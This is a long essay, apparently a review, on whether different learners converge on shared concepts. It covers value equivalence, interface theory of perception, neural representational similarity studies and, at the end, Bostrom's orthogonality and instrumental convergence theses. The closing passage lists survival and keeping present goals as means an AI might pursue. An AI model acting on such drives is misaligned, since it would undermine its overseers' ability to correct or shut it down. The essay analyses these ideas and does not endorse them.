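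A planner of this kind works by repeatedly improving a guess about how much each state is worth in future earnings. Say the first robot's guess is £10 for red and £5 for blue, and it values money a minute from now at 90% of money today. If the object is blue and the robot repaints it, the robot earns nothing this minute and expects

0.9 × (0.8 × £10 + 0.2 × £5) = £8.10.

A false model in which repainting also makes every object heavy gives the same £8.10. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, for a given set of rules for acting and a given set of guesses, if both models give the same result for every such calculation. The false model is not value equivalent to the true one for the second robot. If that robot guesses that heavy objects are worth £10 and light ones £5, repainting a light object is worth £4.50 under the true model and £9 under the false one.

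A robot that might have to do either job, and finds out which only later, must keep track of all four states. Even then its model need not be completely right. A full model of the workshop has 24 free numbers, because each of the two actions in each of the four states requires three probabilities (the fourth follows from them). Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model with S states and A actions has to give correct answers for m independent rules for acting and k independent guesses, at most

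S × (S × A − m × k)

of its numbers remain free. "Always repaint" and "always swap the filling" are two independent rules, so m is 2 here.

| What the robot may have to earn money from | Independent guesses (k) | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2 | 16 |
| Colour or weight | 3 | 8 |
| Colour, weight, or the object being both red and heavy | 4 | 0 |

Any guess based on colour alone combines two basic guesses, the value of red and the value of blue, so more practice with colour never gets the robot below 16. A robot with both jobs must know how each action affects colour and how it affects weight, but it can still be wrong about whether colour and weight tend to change together, a mistake the third job would expose.

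*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can do one job perfectly with any of many different world models. This is generally true even if the model must correctly predict the long-run reward of every possible rule for acting. The best plan according to any such model is also the best plan in the real environment. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, the training of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, can be understood as a search for such a model. Skill at one job therefore constrains an agent's world model much less than skill at a variety of jobs does.

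### Perception tuned to fitness

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman applies similar reasoning to evolution. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain his interface theory of perception with a frog whose eggs fail to hatch if the water is too salty or too fresh. If equally few eggs would hatch in a pool that is too salty and one that is too fresh, the frog gains nothing by telling them apart. Natural selection should therefore give it one percept for good water and another for bad water, but none for the amount of salt. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, which shows two files side by side in a folder even if the disk stores them far apart. He suggests that even space and time may be features of the interface, with little basis in external reality.

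Hoffman and his colleagues supported the theory with simulations of evolution in which a resource comes in eleven amounts and an agent sees each amount as either red or green. The payoffs for amounts 1 to 11 might be 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. Perception counts as accurate if each colour covers an unbroken range of amounts. If an agent sees 1 to 6 as red and 7 to 11 as green, red is worth 11 on average and green 9.2, so the colours hardly help it to choose. If it sees 4 to 8 as green and everything else as red, green is worth 17.6 on average and red only 4. Agents of the second kind drove those with accurate perception almost to extinction.

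Berke and colleagues reply that the frog has other goals. The most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water, so a frog that can't tell fresh pools from salty ones will often go hungry. Perception also doesn't seem to change to suit the goal of the moment. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines keep looking unequal even after you measure them. In new simulations, Berke and colleagues gave agents several payoff functions but only one way of seeing. The agents always knew which function applied and could choose red or green accordingly. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times, for 1,500 generations.

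| Number of payoff functions | Runs in which accurate perception was most common at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The agents were only modestly accurate. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of them ended up splitting the eleven amounts near the middle, so they could see only whether an amount was small or large. Each payoff function was also a smooth curve, so neighbouring amounts had similar payoffs. If the payoffs had varied at random from one amount to the next, agents would have gained nothing by giving neighbouring amounts the same colour. The agents became sensitive to the order of the amounts because that order mattered for nearly all their goals.

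The reply also fails if perception can change with the goal, because an agent could then use a different interface for each task. Psychologists still disagree about whether it can, and Berke and colleagues present their conclusion as conditional on perception being inflexible.

Accuracy may also be hard to define outside a simulation. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* retells a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose friend remarked that people naturally thought the sun went round the earth because it looks as if it does. Wittgenstein asked how the sky would have looked if it had seemed that the earth was turning instead. It would have looked exactly the same, so it is hard to say what a more accurate percept would have been.

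### Different cameras and different games

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum essay, makes a similar case against the natural abstraction hypothesis. It argues that when two systems use the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. Suppose two systems with the same goals explore the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. Defenders of the hypothesis would make an exception for the difference in cameras. The essay accepts this exception but argues that they will also need exceptions for differences in surroundings, computing power and goals. With enough exceptions, the hypothesis would amount to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

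The essay isolates the effect of goals with a game on a 6 by 6 grid of pixels, each of which a player can turn black or white. One player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the inner 4 by 4 square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concept of a top half and the second the concept of a rim. These concepts are as unrelated as colour and weight in the workshop, because each half of the grid contains 10 rim pixels and 8 inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. A player with plenty of memory might form neither concept, because it could list the right action for every pixel.

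A defender replied in the comments that every environment has a definite set of natural concepts. Narrow or weak agents use only some of them, the defender argued, but agents that can pursue a wide range of goals need nearly all of them. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, for instance, but acquired concepts of both as their abilities grew. The defender added that reasoning without natural concepts is possible but would require enormous computing power or data, and that it would count against the hypothesis if generally capable agents with different goals did not converge. Another commenter pointed out that if both players used the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

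If this reply is right, the two workshop robots hold different parts of a single structure. A third robot is harder to fit into this account. It earns £1 for every minute that the object is a "match", meaning either red and heavy or blue and light. The robot needs only the states "match" and "no match", because repainting switches between them 80% of the time and swapping the filling does so 90% of the time. Knowing whether the object is a match gives no information about its colour alone or its weight alone. A defender of the reply might call a match an artificial combination of two natural concepts, but weight could equally be defined as a combination of colour and match.

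The defender can answer by pointing to the robots' actions. Colour and weight are the only pair of these concepts for which each action changes just one. Repainting changes colour but not weight, whereas it changes both colour and whether there is a match. So the way the workshop works favours colour and weight, whatever the robots earn money from, though it might not for robots with different tools.

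### The choice of coarse-graining

An objection from 2026 extends dependence on the observer to thermodynamics, where the natural abstraction hypothesis has its clearest examples. Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts the microscopic arrangements of a gas that are compatible with its large-scale state. There are infinitely many such arrangements because the positions and speeds of molecules vary continuously, so physicists divide the possibilities into small cells to get a finite count. This is called coarse-graining. They must also choose which large-scale quantities define the state. The laws of motion determine neither the cells nor these quantities. If physicists skip the coarse-graining and follow the exact probability distribution of an isolated gas, the entropy they calculate never increases.

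The size of the cells matters little, because smaller cells add the same amount to the entropy of every state and leave the differences between states unchanged. The choice of quantities to measure matters more. Suppose a gas occupies the two outer quarters of a box, with equal amounts on each side, and somebody has just removed the partitions that kept it out of the middle. An observer who measures only how much gas is in each half correctly finds an even division and has no reason to expect a change. An observer who measures each quarter correctly finds the gas far from equilibrium and predicts that it will spread.

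But once the gas has settled, both observers find it evenly spread and at the same temperature, and Wentworth's description of temperature as natural is about a settled gas. Most ways of grouping the arrangements would produce quantities that follow no simple law. The objection therefore shows that physics leaves observers some freedom in choosing quantities, especially while a system is changing, but not that the choice is arbitrary.

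### Which information would every agent keep?

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), another forum essay, looks for the simplest setting in which to state the hypothesis formally. An agent sees the state of the world, records one of a limited number of possible notes about it, and later chooses an action using only that note. The essay asks when agents with different goals would want to keep the same information.

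This view starts from a theorem by David Blackwell, who also helped to prove the theorem on the merging of opinions. Blackwell's theorem compares two sources of information, which statisticians call experiments. The first is at least as good as the second for every possible goal if and only if someone could produce the second from the first by dropping details or adding noise. A report of the object's colour and weight is at least as good for every robot as a report of its colour alone, because the robot can ignore the weight. Nobody can turn a colour report into a weight report, or the reverse, so which of those is better depends on the robot's job.

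Agents with limited memory therefore have no single way of grouping states that is best for every goal. There are seven ways to sort the four states of the workshop into two groups, and each is the best possible for some goal. For any two of these groupings, each is better than the other for some goal.

Agents may agree, however, if they share a world that restricts how they can get what they want. One of the essay's examples works like a safe with two combination locks. Opening either lock gives an agent its choice of prize, and different agents want different prizes. The first lock has four possible codes but jams 1% of the time. The second has five possible codes and never jams. Somebody changes both codes at random. Each agent sees the new codes and must carry a note to the safe.

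An agent that can write only four different notes should record the first lock's code, which gives it a 99% chance of success. Four notes can't distinguish the second lock's five codes, so relying on that lock would give it at most an 80% chance. An agent that can write five different notes should record the second lock's code and will always succeed. This holds whatever prize the agent wants. Because the two locks' codes are unrelated, being able to write one more different note completely changes what an agent should record.

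In another of the essay's examples, all agents agree on what to record if they can write four notes, disagree if they can write between five and thirteen, and agree again at fourteen. *Natural Abstraction* concludes that agents in the same environment almost always share some preferences about information, though how many depends on the environment. It finds no general reason why agents with different capacities should keep related information. But the setting is very simple. It ignores how much computation agents need, and it has no notion of distance, which Wentworth's argument for natural abstractions relies on.

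### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, is a middle position named after convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different-looking ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. But all three are vertebrates, and squid, which hunt in the same water without a backbone, have a quite different shape. According to the hypothesis, learners likewise arrive at the same concepts if they have similar data and senses, live at a similar scale and are under similar pressure to compress what they know.

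The need to compress is probably the most widespread pressure on agents' world models. An exact description of an apple's atoms would need something like 10²⁵ numbers, while a few numbers for its position and movement are enough for most purposes. Any agent with finite memory benefits from treating the apple as one object. Supporters of the hypothesis therefore expect arithmetic and the idea of a physical object to be very widely shared. They expect agents of roughly human size to share concepts such as liquids and containers, and agents that study people or learn from human data to share the concepts of chairs, money and promises.

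Image classifiers provide some evidence that a learner's design matters too. They usually label photographs as people would, but a barely noticeable change to the pixels can make a classifier mistake an apple for a toaster. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. To make one of these classifiers label a picture of a cloud as a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and use the white of the cloud as snow, which also makes the picture look more like a mountain to people. So changing the design brought the classifier's concepts closer to human ones, even with the same kind of photographs.

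Both sides can cite this result as support. It suggests that human-like concepts depend on how a learner processes its data, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts. But an apple remains an apple as you walk away from it, and a classifier that labels it differently at each resolution fails to capture a fact about the world.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, so most evidence for natural abstractions supports both equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the conditions, for example by training capable agents with different senses on data from a different scale. If the agents still formed the same concepts, that would favour the natural abstraction hypothesis.

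### How varied must the goals be?

The two sides agree that an agent with one narrow goal can leave most of the world out of its model, and that an agent with every possible goal can't leave anything out. The theorem that general agents contain world models is close to the second extreme, because the goals it covers test every transition between states. The two sides disagree about how varied an agent's goals must be before its model stops depending on them.

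According to Grimm and colleagues' formula, every number in the model is fixed once there are as many independent guesses as there are states, and enough independent rules for acting. In the workshop, that took four guesses. A world with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million states, and no agent has goals varied enough to supply a million independent guesses. But if each feature changes independently of the others, and this independence is built into the agent's model, 20 jobs are enough, one for each feature. The variety of goals an agent needs therefore depends largely on whether the world divides into a manageable number of parts. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis think it does.

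Simulations by Berke and colleagues suggest that a few goals may not be enough even in a simple world. In a world with eleven amounts and two colours, five payoff functions hardly improved on one. But those agents had far less capacity than a person or a modern AI system, and they had to evolve one fixed way of seeing for all their goals.

Agents can also have many goals without forming similar world models. People have many different goals, but almost nobody cares where a particular air molecule is. An agent that designed proteins and one that built bridges could each pursue thousands of goals and still have little use for each other's concepts, at least until they had to work together. More goals also don't help an agent that has no room for a larger model. A workshop robot with only two states would have to neglect one of its two jobs, and its choice might depend on which job brought more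 reward.

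## Do neural networks come to represent the world alike? The evidence

Experiments can partly answer whether learners with different goals and senses end up with the same concepts, and neural networks are the easiest learners to examine. Researchers can give two networks the same inputs, read the numbers inside them, and check whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other. Comparing the numbers one by one is useless, because two networks can store the same information in lists of different lengths and in a different order.

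### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On their view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will come to represent that world. Quanta Magazine (2026) dates the start of the project to early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Much of the earlier research had covered only networks that process images.

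Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one. They also expect size to help. If some representation is best, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it. Networks are also biased towards simple functions, and they think this bias grows with size, so large networks should be unlikely to learn most of the complicated alternatives. Their experiments measured similarity but did not separate these causes.

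They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised case. The world is a sequence of separate events, and a camera or a writer records each one without ever giving two different events the same record. A network learns to tell pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. For the best such network, the similarity of two records a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

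Suppose beaches and the sea each make up 10% of events. If they occurred independently, a beach would appear next to the sea in 1% of pairs. If they appear together in 5% of pairs instead, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. If offices also make up 10% of events but appear next to beaches in only 0.1% of pairs, the similarity of beaches and offices is about −2.3. These probabilities are the same whether the records are photographs or words, so a vision network and a language network arrive at the same similarities.

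Huh and colleagues found some support for the theory by comparing maps of colours. They made one map from how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs, and others from language models' representations of 20 colour words. The maps roughly matched each other and a standard map of how people perceive colour.

The proof requires records that lose no information, and a caption that leaves out a car's colour breaks this condition. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks cannot converge fully if their inputs contain different information. When they shortened the captions of pictures, language models' representations of the captions became less similar to vision networks' representations of the pictures.

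Even in the ideal case, the networks' shared representation captures only how often events occur together, which would not be enough to determine whether the machine with the coloured lights contained Ada's coin or Ben's urn.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured similarity between real networks mainly by counting shared neighbours. Suppose a vision network processes pictures of five things and a language network processes the pictures' captions. For each thing, we list the two others that each network represents most similarly to it, then count how many appear on both networks' lists.

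| Thing | Nearest two in the vision network | Nearest two in the language network | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Car | bus, wolf | bus, dog | 0.5 |
| Bus | car, wolf | car, dog | 0.5 |

The average is 0.70, compared with 0.50 expected by chance. The chance score is so high because each thing's two nearest neighbours come from only four candidates. With n inputs and k neighbours each, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

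Another approach compares all the similarities at once. For each of two networks, researchers make a table (the network's kernel) of the similarity between every pair of inputs. They then subtract averages and calculate something close to a correlation between the two tables. The most widely used version is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. CKA also counts pairs of unrelated inputs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and Huh and colleagues thought that agreement about such pairs might not matter. They also report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, which is a reason for some caution about their choice of measure.

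Their first experiment compared 78 vision networks by the ten nearest neighbours each network gave to each of 1,000 photographs. Networks that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks shared more neighbours with each other, while the weak networks differed from one another. But dozens of these networks differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of competence from the effect of similar training data.

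The second experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with vision networks, even when the language models had been trained only on text and the vision networks only on images. Vision networks trained with captions scored higher still. Language models that were more similar to one leading vision network also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. Yet the highest score was only 0.16, which means that on average the two networks agreed on fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

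### Correcting for width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. For two networks that output random Gaussian numbers, CKA is about w/(w + n), where w is the width and n is the number of inputs. It is about 0.5 when the width equals the number of inputs, and 0.89 when the width is eight times as large, as it was for the widest models in the study. In a very wide space, random lists of numbers are almost equally dissimilar, so each network's table of similarities contains little besides the similarity of every input to itself, and any two such tables look alike. Width also inflates the scores of networks that really are similar. If two networks share half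 of their variation, their true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs the measured value approaches 1 as they get wider. Width doesn't affect the chance score for shared neighbours.

The other cause is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600. The highest of 1,600 random scores tends to exceed the highest of 144.

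Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired each picture with another picture's caption, compared all the layers again, recorded the highest score, and repeated this hundreds of times. They set the threshold for chance at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

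They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same kinds of models and Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, standard version | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version designed to remove bias from small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
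| Procrustes (rotates one representation to fit the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the global trend largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some trend, but the version of CKA with its own correction shows none. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but most of the evidence that global similarity increases as models improve is gone.

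The trend for neighbours remained, but the networks matched only in which inputs were close, not in how close they were. When Gröger and colleagues used a form of CKA that depends on exact distances between close inputs, most pairs of networks were no more similar than expected by chance. They found the same pattern between videos and text, though there the trend for neighbours appeared only with the two larger video networks. They therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one and follows from it.

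Most of Huh and colleagues' evidence came from measuring shared neighbours, so the correction hardly changes it. The result is harder to reconcile with their theorem, which fixes the similarity of every pair of inputs, including pairs such as a beach and an office. If real networks were approaching the end point the theorem describes, global similarity should also rise with ability.

A supporter could reply that CKA is too strict. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", so whether two networks count as similar depends heavily on which transforms are allowed. Suppose two networks both encode colour and weight as separate directions, but one stretches the direction for colour. The distances between objects then differ across the two networks, so CKA falls, even though a linear map would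 convert one representation into the other. Gröger and colleagues also tried a measure that ignores such stretching along each network's main directions of variation. The trend disappeared under that measure too, although they were able to run it on only one family of vision networks.

### Similar representations and wrong answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) investigated whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 16 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The main comparison covered all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, at the last token of each problem, just before the answer.

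| What they compared | CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 | not given |
| Layers after it | 0.274 | not given |
| Trained networks | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| The same networks before any training | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The models were most alike on the problems they failed. If networks converge because they represent reality well, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems they solve. Usama and Chang suggest that a model's attention spreads over the whole text when a problem is too hard, which reduces the differences between models. Attention was more diffuse on harder problems in the six models they checked, but this is only a correlation.

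The averages also hide differences between subjects. The pattern was clear in science and truthfulness, almost absent in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

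Inflation by width is a serious concern here, because each group had only about 200 problems and every model represented each problem with more than a thousand numbers. The five problems that all 14 models solved had a CKA of 0.912, but a sample that small could produce such a score by itself. Inflation probably doesn't explain the main contrast, though, because the hard and easy groups were similar in size (201 and 224 problems) and the shared-neighbour scores, which would be only about 0.025 by chance, differed in the same way. The difference in CKA was even larger for four models without instruction tuning (0.962 on 173 hard problems and 0.827 on 100 easy ones), although inflation should have raised the score more for the smaller, easy group.

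The "decision" in the table is the first layer from which a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer will be correct. The models were much more alike before this layer than after it, so most of their similarity was in how they read the problem. Some of the later difference may be superficial, because the last layers prepare the next token and the models divide words into tokens differently.

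Usama and Chang also tested whether the models shared information about correctness. A classifier trained on one model's representations predicted whether another model would be right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information from a model changed 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, so it may not have found much information to remove.

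The biggest challenge to the Platonic hypothesis is that the untrained networks, which had random weights, were more alike than the trained ones. This is probably because even a random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so two questions that share many words remain neighbours. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out alike and training makes them less so. That may be true of language models given the same text, but it doesn't explain why a language model that has learned more is more similar to a vision network. Huh and colleagues included only one untrained network among their 78, so they could not tell how much of the similarity came from the networks' design.

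### Models of matter, simulated worlds and brains

Scientific models allow a test with data that depend less on human language. In 2025 Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins, whose inputs were text strings, graphs or positions of atoms. On structures like those in their training data, the models that performed well had similar representations, while those of weak models differed. On very unfamiliar structures, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information. Models can therefore have very similar representations when they succeed or when they fail, as was also true of the language models.

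Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict the consequences of actions. Each system had a fixed vision network, which turned a camera image into numbers, and a predictor, which learned how those numbers would change after an action. They used seven vision networks, predictors with the same basic design, and five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and manipulating a rope. Their reference was a predictor that planned well and used a small version of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels.

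Over the first ten passes through the training data, most predictors came to share more neighbours with the reference. The gains were largest for predictors that took their inputs from two vision networks trained quite differently from DINOv2, one to match images with text and the other to fill in missing parts of images. The predictors did not simply inherit this similarity from the vision networks, since after one pass they usually shared fewer neighbours with the reference than those networks did, and then often recovered with further training. After ten passes, similarity did not keep rising steadily.

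The exception was a predictor that used ResNet, an older vision network that isn't a transformer. Its representations stayed far from the reference, and it planned badly on most of the tasks. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the systems with the three larger versions of DINOv2 (72% to 74%), whose representations were much closer to the reference. So in that task at least, agents with quite different representations could be about equally capable.

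Li and colleagues also tested whether one network can use another's representation. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small connecting networks, a method called stitching. The two tasks were the maze and a room divided by a wall.

| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP (images matched with text) | 90% | 62% |
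| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE (missing parts of images) | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |

The original DINOv2 and SigLIP systems succeeded in every maze trial and in 86% to 90% of wall trials. So the halves are partly interchangeable, but only in some combinations. The intact MAE system succeeded in 56% of wall trials, yet its first half was almost useless to the DINOv2 predictor. These results go further than shared neighbours by showing that one network can sometimes use another's representation. They can't show how much the common design and training data contributed.

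Brains are an attractive comparison because their design is very different from that of artificial networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If scale and better training push networks towards a faithful representation of reality, and brains have such a representation too, then scale and better training should also make networks more similar to brains. Huh and colleagues cite several studies that find substantial similarity between networks and brains. One of these found that training data played a large part in the similarity.

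Comparisons between brains and networks have the same measurement problems. Gröger and colleagues cite research in which the choice of similarity measure changed which networks appeared most brain-like, and other work in which methods with many adjustable parameters inflated the match. Brains and networks also share more experience than it may seem, because people take the photographs and write the sentences that the networks learn from.

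### When models make the same mistake

Language models often give the same wrong answers, which we would not expect if networks were becoming alike only because they were getting closer to the truth. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

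Models share some errors for ordinary reasons. One wrong option may be much more tempting than the others, to people as well as models, or the answer key may be wrong. More accurate models also fail mostly on difficult questions, where tempting mistakes may be more common. Still, shared errors make agreement among models weaker evidence of truth.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer a third of the time, so an answer they share is correct about 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 12%, and they give the same answer in 60% of their joint failures. A shared answer is then correct about 91% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make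 agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, even though each model is as accurate as before.

Similar representations are not a reliable sign that models are right. In Usama and Chang's experiment, the two models' representations were more similar on problems both got wrong (CKA 0.959) than on problems both got right (0.897). The number of problems behind each figure varied between pairs of models, and CKA can be inflated in small samples, which may account for part of the difference.

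### One world, shared data or shared design

The three main explanations for similar representations are that networks learn about the same world, that they learn from overlapping data, and that they have similar designs. Huh and colleagues favour the first but acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that they all favour designs that suit the available hardware. Both habits could make networks similar even if learning about the same world did not. Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025), whose work Usama and Chang cite, found that overlap in training data and tasks causes similarity.

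Philosophical critics doubt that similarity could establish the Platonic hypothesis even if the measurements were perfect. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects that Huh and colleagues describe the end point of convergence as a probability distribution over events, which representations cannot converge to because it is not itself a representation. This is a fair criticism of how they state the hypothesis, but the end point in their theorem, a particular pattern of similarities, is suitable.

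*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network becomes active for photographs of sheep and for photographs of empty green hillsides. It might represent sheep and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "sheep or green hillside" and never be mistaken. Correlations between inputs and activity fit both descriptions. A second network trained on the same photographs could have the same fault, and the two would then be perfectly aligned. The paper suggests basing the analysis on what a network uses its representation to do.

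To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to vary the world, the data and the design independently. Simulators make this possible. Researchers could build two worlds with the same objects but different rules about which objects occur together and what happens when something pushes them. They could then train networks of several designs to different levels of ability and compare their representations of the same objects, with Gröger and colleagues' correction and with untrained copies as a baseline. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts where similarity should increase with ability:

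| Pair of networks | If the world is the cause | If shared data are the cause | If shared design is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same world, separate data, different designs | Increases | No increase | No increase |
| Same world, same data, different designs | Increases | Increases | No increase |
| Different worlds, same design | No increase | No increase | Increases |

The separate data in the first row would have to come from different sensors and different parts of the world, or the networks could learn the same accidental patterns from both sets.

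Such an experiment could also address the disjunction problem. Researchers could fit a translation between two networks on some objects, then change one network's representation of another object from light to heavy and translate that change into the second network. If both networks then predicted that the object would be harder to push, their similarity would extend to their predictions about its behaviour. If only the first network's prediction changed, their representations would have the same neighbours, but the networks would not share a concept of weight.

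## Do capable agents converge on goals, and does that need shared beliefs?

Two agents could share the concept of weight and still want to do different things with heavy objects. Agreement about the world is separate from agreement about goals, so agents can agree on both, on only one of them, or on neither.

| | Agents come to share goals | Agents keep different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to share a world model | They see the same facts and want the same things. Some moral philosophers expect this even of final goals. | They agree about the facts but want different things. Bostrom thinks this is possible for final goals at almost any level of intelligence. |
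| Agents keep different world models | They divide up the world differently but all seek survival, energy and matter. | Each models what serves its own purposes, and those purposes have nothing in common. |

Bostrom's full view involves both goals and beliefs. He argues that capable agents with different final goals would want some of the same means because they would correctly see that those means are useful. Anyone who claims that capable agents converge only on goals has to explain how they could want the same means without sharing the belief that those means are useful.

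### Can any final goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

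One reason for accepting the thesis is the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Suppose Ada and Ben both believe that a drug would save a stranger's life. On Hume's view, this belief gives them no motive to fetch the drug unless they also want the stranger to live, or want something else that fetching it would bring. Better reasoning would improve their beliefs about the drug without giving them either desire.

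Some philosophers object that moral beliefs are different. If there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved by them, a capable enough agent might discover those facts and come to want what is good. Bostrom answers that such an agent could still have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. He adds that an agent could be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the moral beliefs that would motivate it, or could have a mind with nothing like beliefs and desires.

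Bostrom also says he is discussing intelligence, not rationality in the fullest sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will come on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but notes that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

This answer works partly because of how Bostrom defines intelligence. It leaves open whether an agent that learned to predict everything, including human moral arguments, would tend to become moral. But an agent can understand what people consider wrong without caring about it, as successful con artists do.

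*General purpose intelligence*, a forum essay, tries to shift the burden of proof to those who deny the thesis. It argues that they must believe that for some goal, no efficient agent could exist, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. Anyone who claims that all the superintelligent systems humans might build would end up with the same few goals must also hold that designers who wanted some other goal, and knew about the pull towards the common ones, would fail to prevent this however hard they tried. The essay repeats a commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

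These arguments make it hard to believe that intelligent agents must share final goals, but they don't show that every goal is equally likely in practice. Bostrom suggests predicting an agent's goals from what its designers intended or, if it was copied from a human mind, from that person's goals.

### The means that different goals might share

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discusses five, each with exceptions:

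- Survival, as with the agent that counts sand on Boracay. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy.
- Keeping its present final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it continues to want it. But it might change its goals to win the trust of others, or drop part of a goal that costs more to store than it is worth.
- Better reasoning and more knowledge. These improve decisions, but they have costs. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain.
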